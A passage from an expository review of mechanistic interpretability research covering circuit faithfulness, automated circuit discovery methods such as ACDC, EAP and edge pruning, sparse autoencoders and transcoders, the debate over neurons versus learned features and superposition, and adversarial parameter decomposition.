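To test the circuit as a whole, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every attention head outside it with that head's average over the three-name prompts. The logit difference came within 0.46 of the model's 3.56, so the circuit achieved 87% of the full model's performance. This percentage is the circuit's faithfulness. Later studies usually calculate it with the same formula as the patching score:

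faithfulness = (m − b′) / (b − b′)

Here m is the result with only the circuit intact, b is the full model's result on the clean prompts, and b′ is its result on the corrupted ones. The 87% figure comes from the same calculation with b′ set to zero.

The circuit was highly faithful but incomplete, since the model has other ways of doing the task. When the researchers removed all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because eight backup heads took over. A simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference, closer than the 26-head circuit did. To check for missing parts, the researchers removed the same heads from both the circuit and the model and compared the resulting logit differences. Removing random sets of heads, or one class at a time, had similar effects on both. But when they searched for the sets that would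 make the two differ most, they found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference.

The circuit supported a successful prediction. If the model finds the answer by detecting a repeated name, then repeating the correct name as well should cause errors. Inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" made the model prefer the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence was about John, the name already repeated, the error rate was 0.4%. Wang and colleagues point out that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit.

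The account also covers only attention heads. Removing any single MLP block after the first left the model performing well, but removing all of them made the task impossible. The study doesn't explain what those blocks contribute.

### Automating the search

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) divides circuit tracing into three steps. First, researchers choose a behaviour, with prompts and a measure for it. Second, they choose which units to treat as the network's parts, a decision with large consequences. Third, they patch repeatedly to remove every connection the behaviour doesn't need, which is the only step that is easy to automate.

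The automated methods all take a trained model, represented as a graph, and a set of prompts, usually in clean and corrupted pairs. They return a list of edges, the connections between components. Most methods count an attention head's query, key and value inputs separately, which gives GPT-2 small 32,491 edges. The methods differ mainly in how they decide which edges to keep.

Conmy and colleagues' ACDC algorithm starts with the full graph and tests edges one by one, moving from the output back to the input. At each edge, it substitutes the corrupted activation and measures the KL divergence between the resulting output and the full model's output. KL divergence is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ. If the substitution raises the divergence by less than a threshold chosen by the user, ACDC permanently removes the edge. With a threshold of 0.05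 and a current divergence of 0.20, for example, ACDC would remove an edge if the divergence rose to 0.22 but keep it if the divergence rose to 0.31.

ACDC kept 68 edges when tested on prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which the model should complete with a number above 17. Earlier researchers had already found all 68 by hand. But ACDC needs a separate test for every edge, and each test covers the whole set of prompts. It also judges each edge against whatever is still in the graph, and in one case the order of testing changed the result.

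**Attribution patching** replaces these tests with an estimate. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied it to edges and called the result edge attribution patching, or EAP. The attribution score of an edge is

score = (e_corrupted − e_clean) · ∂L/∂e

where e is the activation passing along the edge and L is the measure of behaviour. The gradient ∂L/∂e records how fast L changes when one nudges e in the clean run. If the patch would change an activation by −2 and the gradient is 0.5, the estimated effect is −1. One backward pass gives the gradients for all edges at once, so the method needs only two forward passes and one backward pass for each pair of prompts, however many edges there are. The user then keeps the edges with the largest scores, positive or negative.

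The estimate assumes that the effect of a patch grows linearly with the change in activation, at the rate given by the gradient at the clean activation. Suppose that L equals z until z reaches 1 and then stays at 1, and that z is 3 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. Patching would lower L from 1 to 0, an effect of −1. But L is flat at z = 3, so the gradient and the attribution score are both zero. The KL divergence gives every edge a score of zero, because it is at its minimum when nothing has been patched and all its gradients there are zero.

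Syed and colleagues compared the estimates with actual patching in a small model that completes the documentation of Python functions. The two agreed poorly (R² = 0.27), and the estimates were typically about twice as large as the effects measured by patching. Averaged over three tasks, EAP was still better than ACDC at recovering circuits that people had traced by hand. A rough ranking of edges may be enough for this, and the hand-traced circuits were imperfect too. Syed and colleagues recommend using EAP first to discard most edges, then running ACDC on the rest.

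**EAP-IG** reduces the problem of flat gradients by measuring the gradient at several points. The letters IG stand for integrated gradients, an older technique for explaining which parts of an input matter. Hanna and colleagues blend the starting vectors of the two prompts in different proportions, run the model on each blend, and average the gradients:

score = (e_corrupted − e_clean) · (1/m) Σ ∂L/∂e, summed over m blends

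In the example above, five evenly spaced blends give z = 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3. The gradient is 1 at the first point and 0 at the others, so its average is 0.2 and the score is −3 × 0.2 = −0.6. With many more blends, the score would approach the true value of −1. Hanna and colleagues found that five blends were enough in practice, so the method takes up to five times as much compute as EAP.

EAP-IG's improvement over EAP depended on the task. For subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, EAP's circuits were entirely unfaithful until they contained about 1,000 edges, because EAP underrated the edge from the input to the first MLP block, which the circuit needed to work. EAP-IG did not underrate this edge. But on the indirect object task, both methods levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6 when they used the logit difference, while circuits built from real patching scores soon passed 0.8.

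**Relevance patching** changes the backward pass instead. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) replaces the gradient with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation, which distributes the model's output among earlier activations so that the total stays roughly constant from layer to layer. It computes this coefficient by treating several varying quantities as fixed, including the attention weights and the divisor in the rescaling step before each component. The method takes the same amount of computation as attribution patching, but researchers have to choose suitable rules for each kind of network.

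For the MLP blocks of GPT-2 Large on the indirect object task, relevance patching had a correlation of 0.956 with activation patching, compared with 0.006 for attribution patching. The gains for attention heads were smaller. Attribution patching was also inaccurate on the residual stream, where activations are large and the rescaling step makes a linear approximation fit poorly.

**Learned masks** select all the edges together. In Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, each edge has an adjustable number z between 0 and 1, and passes on

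z × (current activation) + (1 − z) × (corrupted activation).

Training adjusts only the masks and leaves the model's weights fixed. It penalises both differences from the full model's output and keeping too many edges. After training, the method rounds every z to 0 or 1. Unlike ACDC and EAP, it can account for how edges work in combination.

Bhaskar and colleagues compared three methods on the indirect object task, using one H100 processor. The circuits they compared left out 96.6% of the edges. A lower divergence means the circuit's output is closer to the model's.

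| Method | Divergence, 200 prompts | Time, 200 prompts | Divergence, 100,000 prompts | Time, 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 | 5.2 hours | Not run | Not run |
| EAP | 3.47 | 21 seconds | 3.78 | 3.4 hours |
| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 46 minutes | 0.20 | 51 minutes |

Researchers applied Edge Pruning to CodeLlama-13B, a model with about 3.9 million edges, on the task of evaluating logical expressions. A circuit of 1,041 edges achieved 79% accuracy, compared with 82% for the full model. The run needed 32 H100 processors, and the researchers could interpret only a small region of the circuit.

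*Functional Faithfulness in the Wild* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2024) introduces DiscoGP, which learns masks for individual weights as well as edges. It sets whatever it removes to zero, so it looks for stand-alone circuits. It is trained to find a small circuit that gives the same answers as the model and whose removal leaves the model doing no better than guessing. Yu and colleagues report that circuits found by patching often fall to nearly random performance under this stricter test.

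### A recent example: animacy

In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026) asked whether models have a circuit for animacy, the distinction between living agents and inanimate things. "The bridge was inspected by the" is naturally followed by a word such as "engineer", while "The bridge was flooded by the" is naturally followed by one such as "storm". No single word is correct, so they measured the average logit of 400 to 450 nouns for people minus the average logit of a similar number of nouns for inanimate things.

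They tested GPT-2 small, Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3 4B on 9,532 pairs of prompts. A model succeeded on a pair if it favoured people after one prompt and things after the other, which would happen 25% of the time by chance. The models succeeded on 45–50% of pairs. The researchers traced circuits only on these successes, so the circuits don't explain the failures.

For each model, they ranked the edges with EAP-IG on 500 pairs, then looked for the smallest circuit that reached 85% faithfulness on the remaining pairs. Qwen 3 needed 1.74% of its edges, and the other models needed 7–13%. Random sets of edges of the same size had faithfulness at least 85 percentage points lower. Repeating the search with different samples of prompts gave circuits with an overlap of 0.8 to 1.0.

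The researchers then tried the opposite test, corrupting only the highest-ranked edges and leaving the rest of the model intact. Corrupting the top 20 edges reduced faithfulness to below 0.1 in all four models. None of the other sets of 20 they tried from the top 200 reduced it below 0.58. The circuits that could reproduce the behaviour had between about 1,300 and 17,000 edges, so most of their edges were outside the top 20.

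### Sufficiency and necessity

Researchers can test whether a circuit is sufficient for a behaviour by keeping it intact and corrupting the rest of the network, or whether it is necessary by corrupting only the circuit. Faithfulness, as researchers usually calculate it, measures sufficiency.

Redundancy can make a circuit sufficient but not necessary. Wang and colleagues give the example of two identical circuits that run in parallel. Either one alone produces the right answer, so each would pass a test of faithfulness, but removing just one leaves the answer unchanged. When a component needs signals from two heads at once, each head is necessary but not sufficient. Corrupting either head in the clean run destroys the answer, but restoring only one in the corrupted run does not recover it. The direction of patching can therefore determine whether a part looks important.

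A sufficiency result shows that the circuit carries enough of the difference between the paired prompts to reproduce most of the behaviour, but not that the model normally relies on this circuit alone or that no other circuit would do as well. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found two circuits for the indirect object task that overlapped by only 4.1%. Bhaskar and colleagues also warn that even a perfectly faithful circuit may misrepresent the model's computation.

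A necessity result shows that the model can't perform the task in the tested conditions without certain parts, but not that those parts are specialised for the task. In the animacy study, one of the most important connections ran from the input to the first MLP block, the same connection that EAP had missed for subject–verb agreement. This connection may serve many other tasks too. Both kinds of test support the second of the four claims, that a task causally depends on certain parts, but not the third.

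### Why a circuit is relative to the experiment

The circuit that patching finds depends on how the two prompts differ. Patching "key" against "keys" can find parts that carry the noun's number, but not parts that detect that a verb should come next, because those do the same thing in both runs. Swapping "Mary" and "John" throughout the indirect object prompt leaves the repeated name in the same position, so patching would miss the position signal, although that signal carries most of the information that the early heads pass on. Wang and colleagues used three unrelated names so that replacing an activation would also remove the information that a name was repeated.

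The circuit found also depends on which measure of the model's output the method is set to preserve. On the indirect object task, ACDC missed the negative name movers when it was set to preserve the logit difference, because removing them increases that difference. It did find them when set to preserve the model's whole output distribution, but only at very small thresholds.

Researchers disagree most about how to replace the parts outside the circuit. Wang and colleagues avoid setting activations to zero, because later components may rely on their average value, and a network can break when given activations it would never normally produce. Yu and colleagues reply that averages and corrupted activations leave much of the original information in place. For the indirect object task, an average over three-name prompts still carries the information that a name should come next. A circuit found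 this way explains how the model chooses between names, but a stand-alone circuit must also predict that a name comes next. The choice of replacement can determine whether a search succeeds. Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on two tiny transformers that other researchers had built to run known programs, so the right circuits were known. ACDC did poorly with corrupted activations but recovered both circuits perfectly with zeros.

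A circuit depends on the prompts that define the task. The CodeLlama circuit that Bhaskar and colleagues traced on prompts with worked examples had 87% accuracy on such prompts. On prompts that gave only an instruction, it had 76%, compared with 82% for the full model. The animacy circuits that Punzo and colleagues traced kept 69–89% accuracy when the answers were named people and things instead of common nouns. When the sentences changed as well, accuracy fell to between 5% and 52%, although the full models still scored 84–94%. They therefore call their findings "task-relative causal subgraphs" rather than the models' circuit for animacy.

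## Should the parts be neurons, learned features or pieces of the weights?

A circuit can only contain the kinds of part that researchers chose to look for. Most of the circuits above consist of attention heads and whole MLP blocks, and one block may do thousands of different things. Researchers who want finer detail have to pick a smaller unit, and their choice can greatly change how large a circuit appears.

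In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed that the size of a circuit can depend on the choice of units. They gave Llama 3.1 8B sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", which the model should continue with "does" and not "do". They then traced circuits inside the MLP blocks, once using the neurons as units and once using the entries of the vector that each block adds to the residual stream. The circuits made of neurons were about 100 times smaller, even though both kinds of circuit describe the same computation, since multiplying the neurons' activations by a matrix gives the entries of the vector.

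Training probably tends to line up computations with individual neurons because each neuron passes separately through a nonlinear function. Nothing comparable acts on the entries of the residual stream. Rotating the stream, together with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, would not change the model's behaviour.

A poor choice of unit can therefore hide a real division, as in the earlier example of two neurons that each mixed agreement and addition. A very flexible choice may instead produce a tidy division that the network doesn't use. Researchers currently argue for using learned features, neurons, or pieces of the weight matrices as the units.

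### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

The case for learned features starts from superposition. If a network stores more concepts than it has neurons, the neurons cannot match the concepts one to one. A space of n neurons has only n directions at right angles to one another, but if directions may overlap slightly, *what are polysemantic neurons* puts the limit at roughly e^(Cn), where C depends on how much overlap is allowed. If C were 0.1, 100 neurons could hold about 22,000 concepts, one per direction.

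A small example has two neurons and three concepts, whose directions are 120 degrees apart:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−½, √3/2), d₃ = (−½, −√3/2)

The first neuron reacts to all three concepts, so on its own it seems to have no single meaning. As long as only one concept is present at a time, we can easily identify it by measuring the activation along each concept's direction and setting negative results to zero. For the first concept, the measurements are 1, −½ and −½, which become 1, 0 and 0.

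A sparse autoencoder learns directions like these from data. It is a second, simpler network that researchers train on activations recorded from the model. Given an activation x, it computes

f = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_pre

where ReLU sets negative values to zero. Each entry of f is the strength of one learned feature, and the matching column of W_dec is that feature's direction. There are usually many more features than entries in x. In its classic form, training minimises

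‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

with the columns of W_dec held at a fixed length. The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction x̂, and the second penalises active features, so that only a few are active at once. The number λ sets the balance between them. Some later versions drop the penalty and simply keep the k strongest features.

With three features, an autoencoder could reconstruct each concept in the example almost perfectly. But if the first two concepts occur together, x = d₁ + d₂ and the measurements are ½, ½ and −1, so the reconstruction is only half as long as x. The error term is whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct.

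An autoencoder describes what an activation contains, but not how the model computed it. A transcoder addresses this by taking the input of an MLP block and learning to reproduce the block's output:

‖MLP(x) − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The transcoder can then replace the block. Each of its features reads one direction and writes another, as a neuron does, but fewer features than neurons are active at a time. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature can write to several layers. Attention needs a different design because it mixes information from several positions. *Tracing Feature Circuits* (nuppal, 2026) replaces GPT-2 with three kinds of transcoder: one for the queries and keys that set the attention weights, one for the values that the heads move, and one for the MLP blocks.

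### Are learned features the network's own parts?

The number of features that researchers find depends partly on how many the autoencoder or transcoder has room for. A larger one tends to replace a broad feature with several narrow ones, so a feature for dogs might become separate features for different breeds. This is called feature splitting. In the extreme, a transcoder could have a separate feature for every training example. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) trained transcoders with about 4,000 and 32,000 features on the same small language model. Nearly all the features were in use in both cases, and a further check indicated that the larger transcoders had split features rather than discovered new ones.

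The sparsity penalty also causes a related problem called absorption. Suppose a model represents "begins with s" and "snake" by two perpendicular directions of length 1, and the word "snake" activates both. Two separate features would each have strength 1, for a total penalty of 2λ. A single feature pointing along the sum of the two directions would reconstruct the activation equally well with a strength of √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. Training therefore favours a "snake" feature that absorbs the first-letter direction, and a "begins with s" feature that fires on "sand" and "silver" but not on "snake". Ablating the "begins with s" feature to study how the model uses first letters would then give a misleading result.

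Features also depend on the random seed, which sets the arbitrary starting point for training. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in their seeds. In an autoencoder with 131,000 features trained on an MLP block of Llama 3 8B, only about 30% of the features recurred with another seed. Autoencoders with the classic penalty were more stable than those that keep the k strongest features. This is direct evidence against the fourth claim, that the division is the network's own, because the same method produced different divisions of the same network.

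Researchers can measure how much an autoencoder's error term matters by replacing the real activation with the reconstruction and seeing how much the model's loss, its average error in predicting the next token, rises. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, argued that the usual way of reporting this rise understates the damage, because late in training even a slight improvement in loss takes a great deal of computation. By his estimate, inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time usually made a model perform only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, replied that this seemed right but that converting loss into computation is hard to do accurately.

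Later figures are similar in size. Bushnaq and colleagues cite a case in which replacing the activations at one layer of GPT-4 with those reconstructed by a 16-million-feature autoencoder preserved the equivalent of 10% of the model's training. In their own small model, loss rose by less than 5%, from 2.71 to 2.84, which was equivalent to losing 73% of the training.

Features that look meaningful are not strong evidence of how a network is organised. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) includes sparse autoencoders among the methods that can give plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The title refers to a study in which neuroscientists scanned a dead salmon while showing it photographs of people. The standard analysis found brain regions that predicted social emotions because it didn't correct for thousands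 of comparisons.

A single direction doesn't always stand for a single concept. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained one vector that steered a language model towards four different tasks, depending on how strongly he added it to the activations. He also found two vectors that each steered the model towards one task but whose sum steered it towards an unrelated third. Hewitt searched for these vectors deliberately, so they may not be typical, but they show that later layers can treat a direction differently at different strengths. A list that gives each feature one label can't represent this.

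Learned features can still support the second claim. If deleting a feature changes the model's answer, the answer depended on something along that feature's direction, even if another autoencoder would not have found the same feature.

### The return to neurons

Using neurons as the parts requires no second model and leaves no error term, but early attempts to interpret them went badly. In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata recalls two results from 2023. In a small one-layer language model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. A project Cammarata had started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

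Neurons did better in the work of Arora and colleagues. They compared neurons with features from autoencoders that had eight times as many features as the activations have entries. Circuits of neurons were somewhat larger than circuits of learned features when the researchers ranked the parts by integrated gradients, but not when they used relevance patching. With relevance patching, about 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons were enough for almost perfect faithfulness, and removing them eliminated nearly all of the model's preference for the right verb. The researchers found the circuits using 300 pairs of sentences per task and tested them on 40 others.

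The researchers also asked an instruction-tuned version of the same model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, which requires getting from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. Tracing picked out 257 neurons, and the researchers selected 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin", which matched the groups that Anthropic researchers had found in a different model with a cross-layer transcoder. The match is weaker evidence because the researchers knew the earlier result when they chose the 23 neurons. The interventions are more convincing. Rescaling any group except "state" changed the model's top answer, and suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of another state.

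In most current models, a neuron's activation is the product of two numbers and can be positive or negative. Each sign is called a pole, and a neuron's two poles may have different functions. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, has done preliminary audits of the poles in Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. He estimates that roughly 90% have one main function, often with smaller, related ones. About 7% have two related functions, and he does not yet understand the remaining 2–4%.

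The essay attributes most of the apparent confusion to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron first learns to detect one thing and then extends to related things. For example, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might think it combined unrelated patterns.

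**Strong activations.** *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's technical companion to the essay, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In this mixture-of-experts model, each layer has many small MLP blocks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. For each token, the researchers set the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen experts to zero, and the loss rose by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence came from its extreme activations, above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd.

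They identified a neuron's functions by tracing which earlier neurons drove it and which later ones used its output, then grouping the cases that worked in similar ways. Most neurons had a single group or one that was far more important than the rest. AI agents then wrote a short description of each neuron, and a second model used only that description to predict the neuron's behaviour. The second model distinguished passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy, but this is a fairly easy test because random text is usually about something else.

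Simulating a neuron from its description was harder. The researchers removed a neuron, then replaced its strong activations with values that a model had guessed token by token from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could have repaired. Using the descriptions, a model could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons do have unrelated functions.

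*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic's fellows programme, focuses on what a neuron contributes to the output instead of what activates it. A neuron in Llama 3.1 8B promotes the name "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Someone who looked only at the inputs would think the neuron had two unrelated jobs, but its output is the same in both cases.

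A neuron always adds a multiple of one fixed vector to the residual stream. A neuron that served two unrelated concepts should therefore write both whenever it fired, unless it used positive multiples for one and negative multiples for the other. Shone and Dunlap found two unrelated concepts written at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They read the vectors with the J-lens, so their result doesn't cover concepts that the J-lens misses, such as those with no single token.

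They also found that a neuron's output means roughly the same thing across most layers, which they tested by moving outputs from one layer to another. Facts were more spread out, and the researchers usually had to change many neurons before the model got a fact wrong, although most of those neurons represented something related to it. In a companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), neurons detected harmful text better than keyword searches but usually less well than trained classifiers.

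### How the counting rules change the figures

The estimates of 90%, 92.2% and 1% measure different things, and each depends on decisions that reasonable people could make differently, as Cammarata says of the 90% figure. Counting weaker activations gives a neuron more jobs. A neuron for the *Titanic*, for example, responds weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines. If only strong activations count, Cammarata puts the share of neurons without arbitrary mixtures closer to 97%, though from small samples. Someone also has to decide whether similar idioms in two languages are one job or two. The results also depend on the measuring tool. One tool reported unrelated jobs for the *Titanic* neuron because it used only earlier words, when the neuron was often predicting that "boat" would come next.

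This flexibility makes the 90% figure hard to test. If a neuron's jobs count as related whenever a chain of small steps connects them, then "iy" and "do it yourself" are one job, and almost any other set of jobs might be too. The simulation test scores a description by what it predicts, so the result doesn't depend on how one counts the jobs.

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) is the strongest reply to the sparsity result. It measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needs per token to keep its loss from rising by more than 2.9%. As models grew, the share of neurons needed fell, from 37.9% in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose in every family of dense (non-mixture-of-experts) models.

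| Family | Range of sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The post also recalculates Goodfire's figure. Goodfire kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in each layer's chosen experts, or 7.8%, but left intact another expert that processes every token. With that expert's neurons included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule. When all the active neurons are ranked together, the model needs 12% of them to stay within the same limit. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai found that much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which sorts the tokens before they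 reach the neurons. inneratom-ai hasn't repeated this check on Goodfire's model.

A 2.9% rise in loss may matter more than it sounds, since a rise of less than 5% in the small model above was equivalent to losing a lot of training. The conversion between loss and training differs from model to model, so we can't use the small model's result to calculate the equivalent for Qwen.

Predicting ordinary text almost as well as the full model does takes 286,000 neurons per token, while choosing between "does" and "do" takes a circuit of 200. These figures are compatible because the tasks differ. The second kind of sparsity is more useful for studying functional organisation because it concerns one task, but it leaves open how far those 200 neurons also serve other tasks. Arora and colleagues say that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

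Another reply, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), questions how far the findings apply to other models and inputs. It says that at least some of Goodfire's results probably apply to companies' private models, but that nobody can tell while their architectures are secret. It adds that one aim of the field was to predict behaviour in situations unlike the training data. A description that fits a neuron's strongest activations in ordinary text may not predict what happens in those situations.

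### The dispute over superposition

Cammarata goes further and argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for neurons with several meanings. The main evidence comes from InceptionV1, an image-recognition network. Early interpretability researchers studied it closely but could interpret almost none of the neurons in its last layer. In a version with the same size and training data, but with architectural changes that help deep layers learn, Cammarata finds 99–100% of the last-layer neurons easy to interpret. Superposition would also predict that neurons in smaller networks combine more unrelated things. Across versions that differed in size by a factor of 300, the smaller networks instead had coarser neurons, such as one for many kinds of car where a larger network had several.

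The essay also retracts a famous example. In 2019 Cammarata and Chris Olah found a circuit in which a car detector seemed to spread into a set of dog-detecting neurons, and they took this as a sign that the network was storing information about cars there for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now says no later neuron uses that combination of neurons.

*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability*, however, found that principal components explained another image network, AlexNet, more completely than neurons did, and that the explanations were easier to understand. Principal components are the directions along which a network's activations vary most. AlexNet dates from 2012, before the architectural improvements that Cammarata credits, so both findings could be right.

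Neurons with several meanings would not prove superposition either. The post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists three other ways they could arise. One is the rotation in the earlier example. The network might also represent a concept nonlinearly, or build representations from combinations without having separate features at all.

Anthropic's interpretability team still works from the opposite premise. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) treats neurons as contributing to several features depending on the context, and argues that superposition also affects the weights. Even if every feature were correctly identified, the features would have to communicate through a residual stream with fewer dimensions than there are features. Two features that never occur together could therefore be strongly connected even though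 the connection does nothing useful, or even does harm. If this is right, finding clean units wouldn't be enough to read a network's organisation from its connections.

### Pieces of the weights

Neurons and learned features both describe activations. Bushnaq and colleagues, half of them also at Goodfire, divide up the weights instead, with a method called adversarial parameter decomposition. They write each weight matrix W as a sum of simple pieces,

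W ≈ Σ u_c v_cᵀ

so that piece c responds to an input x by producing u_c (v_c · x). It measures the input along one direction, v_c, and writes the result along another, u_c. Mathematicians call such a piece a rank-one matrix. There may be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, which allows the method to separate mechanisms that share neurons.

Any matrix can be a sum of rank-one pieces in infinitely many ways. The researchers narrow the choice with four requirements:

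1. The pieces add up to the original weights. A remainder makes the sum exact, and training keeps this remainder small.
2. As few pieces as possible are needed for any particular input.
3. The needed pieces are enough to produce the model's output, whichever of the others one leaves in.
4. Each piece is as simple as possible. Having rank one helps, and a further penalty encourages the method to break up pieces that are needed very often.

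For the third requirement, which is the unusual one, a second network learns to give each piece an importance g between 0 and 1 for every token. The researchers then multiply the piece by a number m anywhere from g to 1. A piece with g = 1 therefore always stays whole, while one with g = 0 may be kept whole, scaled down or removed. Training penalises any difference between the altered model's output and the original's.

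There are too many combinations to try them all, so the method draws some values of m at random and also runs an adversarial search for the permitted combination that does the most damage. Suppose one piece adds 3 to a token's score and another subtracts 3. Removing both changes nothing, so a test that removed every supposedly unneeded piece at once would miss them. An adversarial search would remove just one, changing the score by 3, and the method would then have to count both pieces as important.

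The same rule should prevent splitting. If the method divided one mechanism into ten narrow copies and marked only one as needed for each input, the search could switch on the other nine, and the output would be far too large. In practice, when the researchers increased the number of available pieces eightfold, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, and sparsity and accuracy hardly changed. By contrast, transcoders of the same model used nearly all their features, as reported above.

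The model had four layers and 67 million weights. Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed all 24 of its matrices other than those that convert tokens to vectors and back. In the main run, 9,972 of 38,912 pieces were in use under a slightly different counting rule, and the model needed an average of 205 of them per token. Many had a recognisable role. One responded to coordinating conjunctions such as "and" and "but", and another to words about position in time. When an AI judge was asked to pick out the odd example from a set of texts that otherwise activated the same piece, its scores were similar to those for transcoder features, provided the researchers ignored importances below 0.1.

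The reconstruction is good only under mild conditions. With all the pieces present but not the remainder, the loss rose from 2.71 to 2.72, which preserved the equivalent of 82% of the model's training. With only the needed pieces present, the loss was between 2.94 and 3.02, equivalent to 8–12%. The reconstruction also failed under adversarial search, with its divergence from the original model's output reaching 0.83 after 20 steps and 25 after 160. The researchers argue that complete robustness wouldn't be desirable, but such a large failure means that the third requirement holds only approximately.

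The decomposition is most informative about attention, where neurons offer no help because attention heads have none. For a query piece q and a key piece k, the attention score between two positions with activations x and y includes a term

(v_q · x)(u_q · u_k)(v_k · y)

for each head, leaving aside an adjustment for the distance between the positions. The total score is the sum of these terms over all pairs of pieces. A piece reads the residual stream once but can write to every head in its layer, and none of the query and key pieces that the researchers examined in the second layer belonged to a single head.

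In that layer, one head attended mainly to the previous token, and researchers would normally have called it the previous-token head. The decomposition traced this behaviour to one query piece and one key piece, which interacted most strongly over short distances in several heads. Removing that query piece greatly reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing any other query piece had little effect. Removing only the interaction between the two pieces eliminated attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them strongly. Researchers who treat heads as units would find several heads doing similar work and might take them for backups of one another.

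The model needs these two pieces for 96.7% and 99.8% of tokens, so they have a general function and are not a module in the sense of the third claim. The method also assumes that the network uses only some of its mechanisms on each input, which presupposes some division of labour. The stable number of pieces is better evidence for the fourth claim than learned features can be, but the pieces still depend on how the researchers define simplicity, and the researchers are not confident that their definition is the best one.

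Linsefors (2026), who also worked on the decomposition, uses it in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* to argue that superposition is less likely in MLP neurons than in the residual stream. The method found fewer pieces in use in the MLP blocks than those blocks have neurons, which one would not expect if the neurons were in superposition. The residual stream has more need for compression because it is much narrower and has to carry information for every later layer. On this view, neurons could be reasonable units inside MLP blocks even though the entries of the residual stream are not.

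## Do large language models divide their work among separate parts?

Even if neurons are reasonable parts to study, groups of them may not form modules. Researchers have looked for modules in two ways. One is to group a network's parts by their connections or activity, then test whether each group has its own function. The other is to start with tasks, find the parts each task needs, and measure how much the parts for different tasks overlap.

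### Clusters in the weights

Attempts to find modules from connections began with image-recognition networks. Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, turned each network into a graph whose nodes are neurons (or, in convolutional networks, sets of neurons called channels). The strength of the edge between two neurons is the size of the weight connecting them, whatever its sign. The researchers then looked for groups with strong edges inside them and weak edges between them. Their measure of a division into k groups is the normalised cut,

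n-cut = Σ W(Xᵢ) / vol(Xᵢ), summed over the groups X₁ to X_k

where W(Xᵢ) is the total strength of the edges that leave group Xᵢ, and vol(Xᵢ) adds up the strength of every edge attached to each of its neurons. An edge inside the group therefore counts twice, once for each end. A lower n-cut means a cleaner division.

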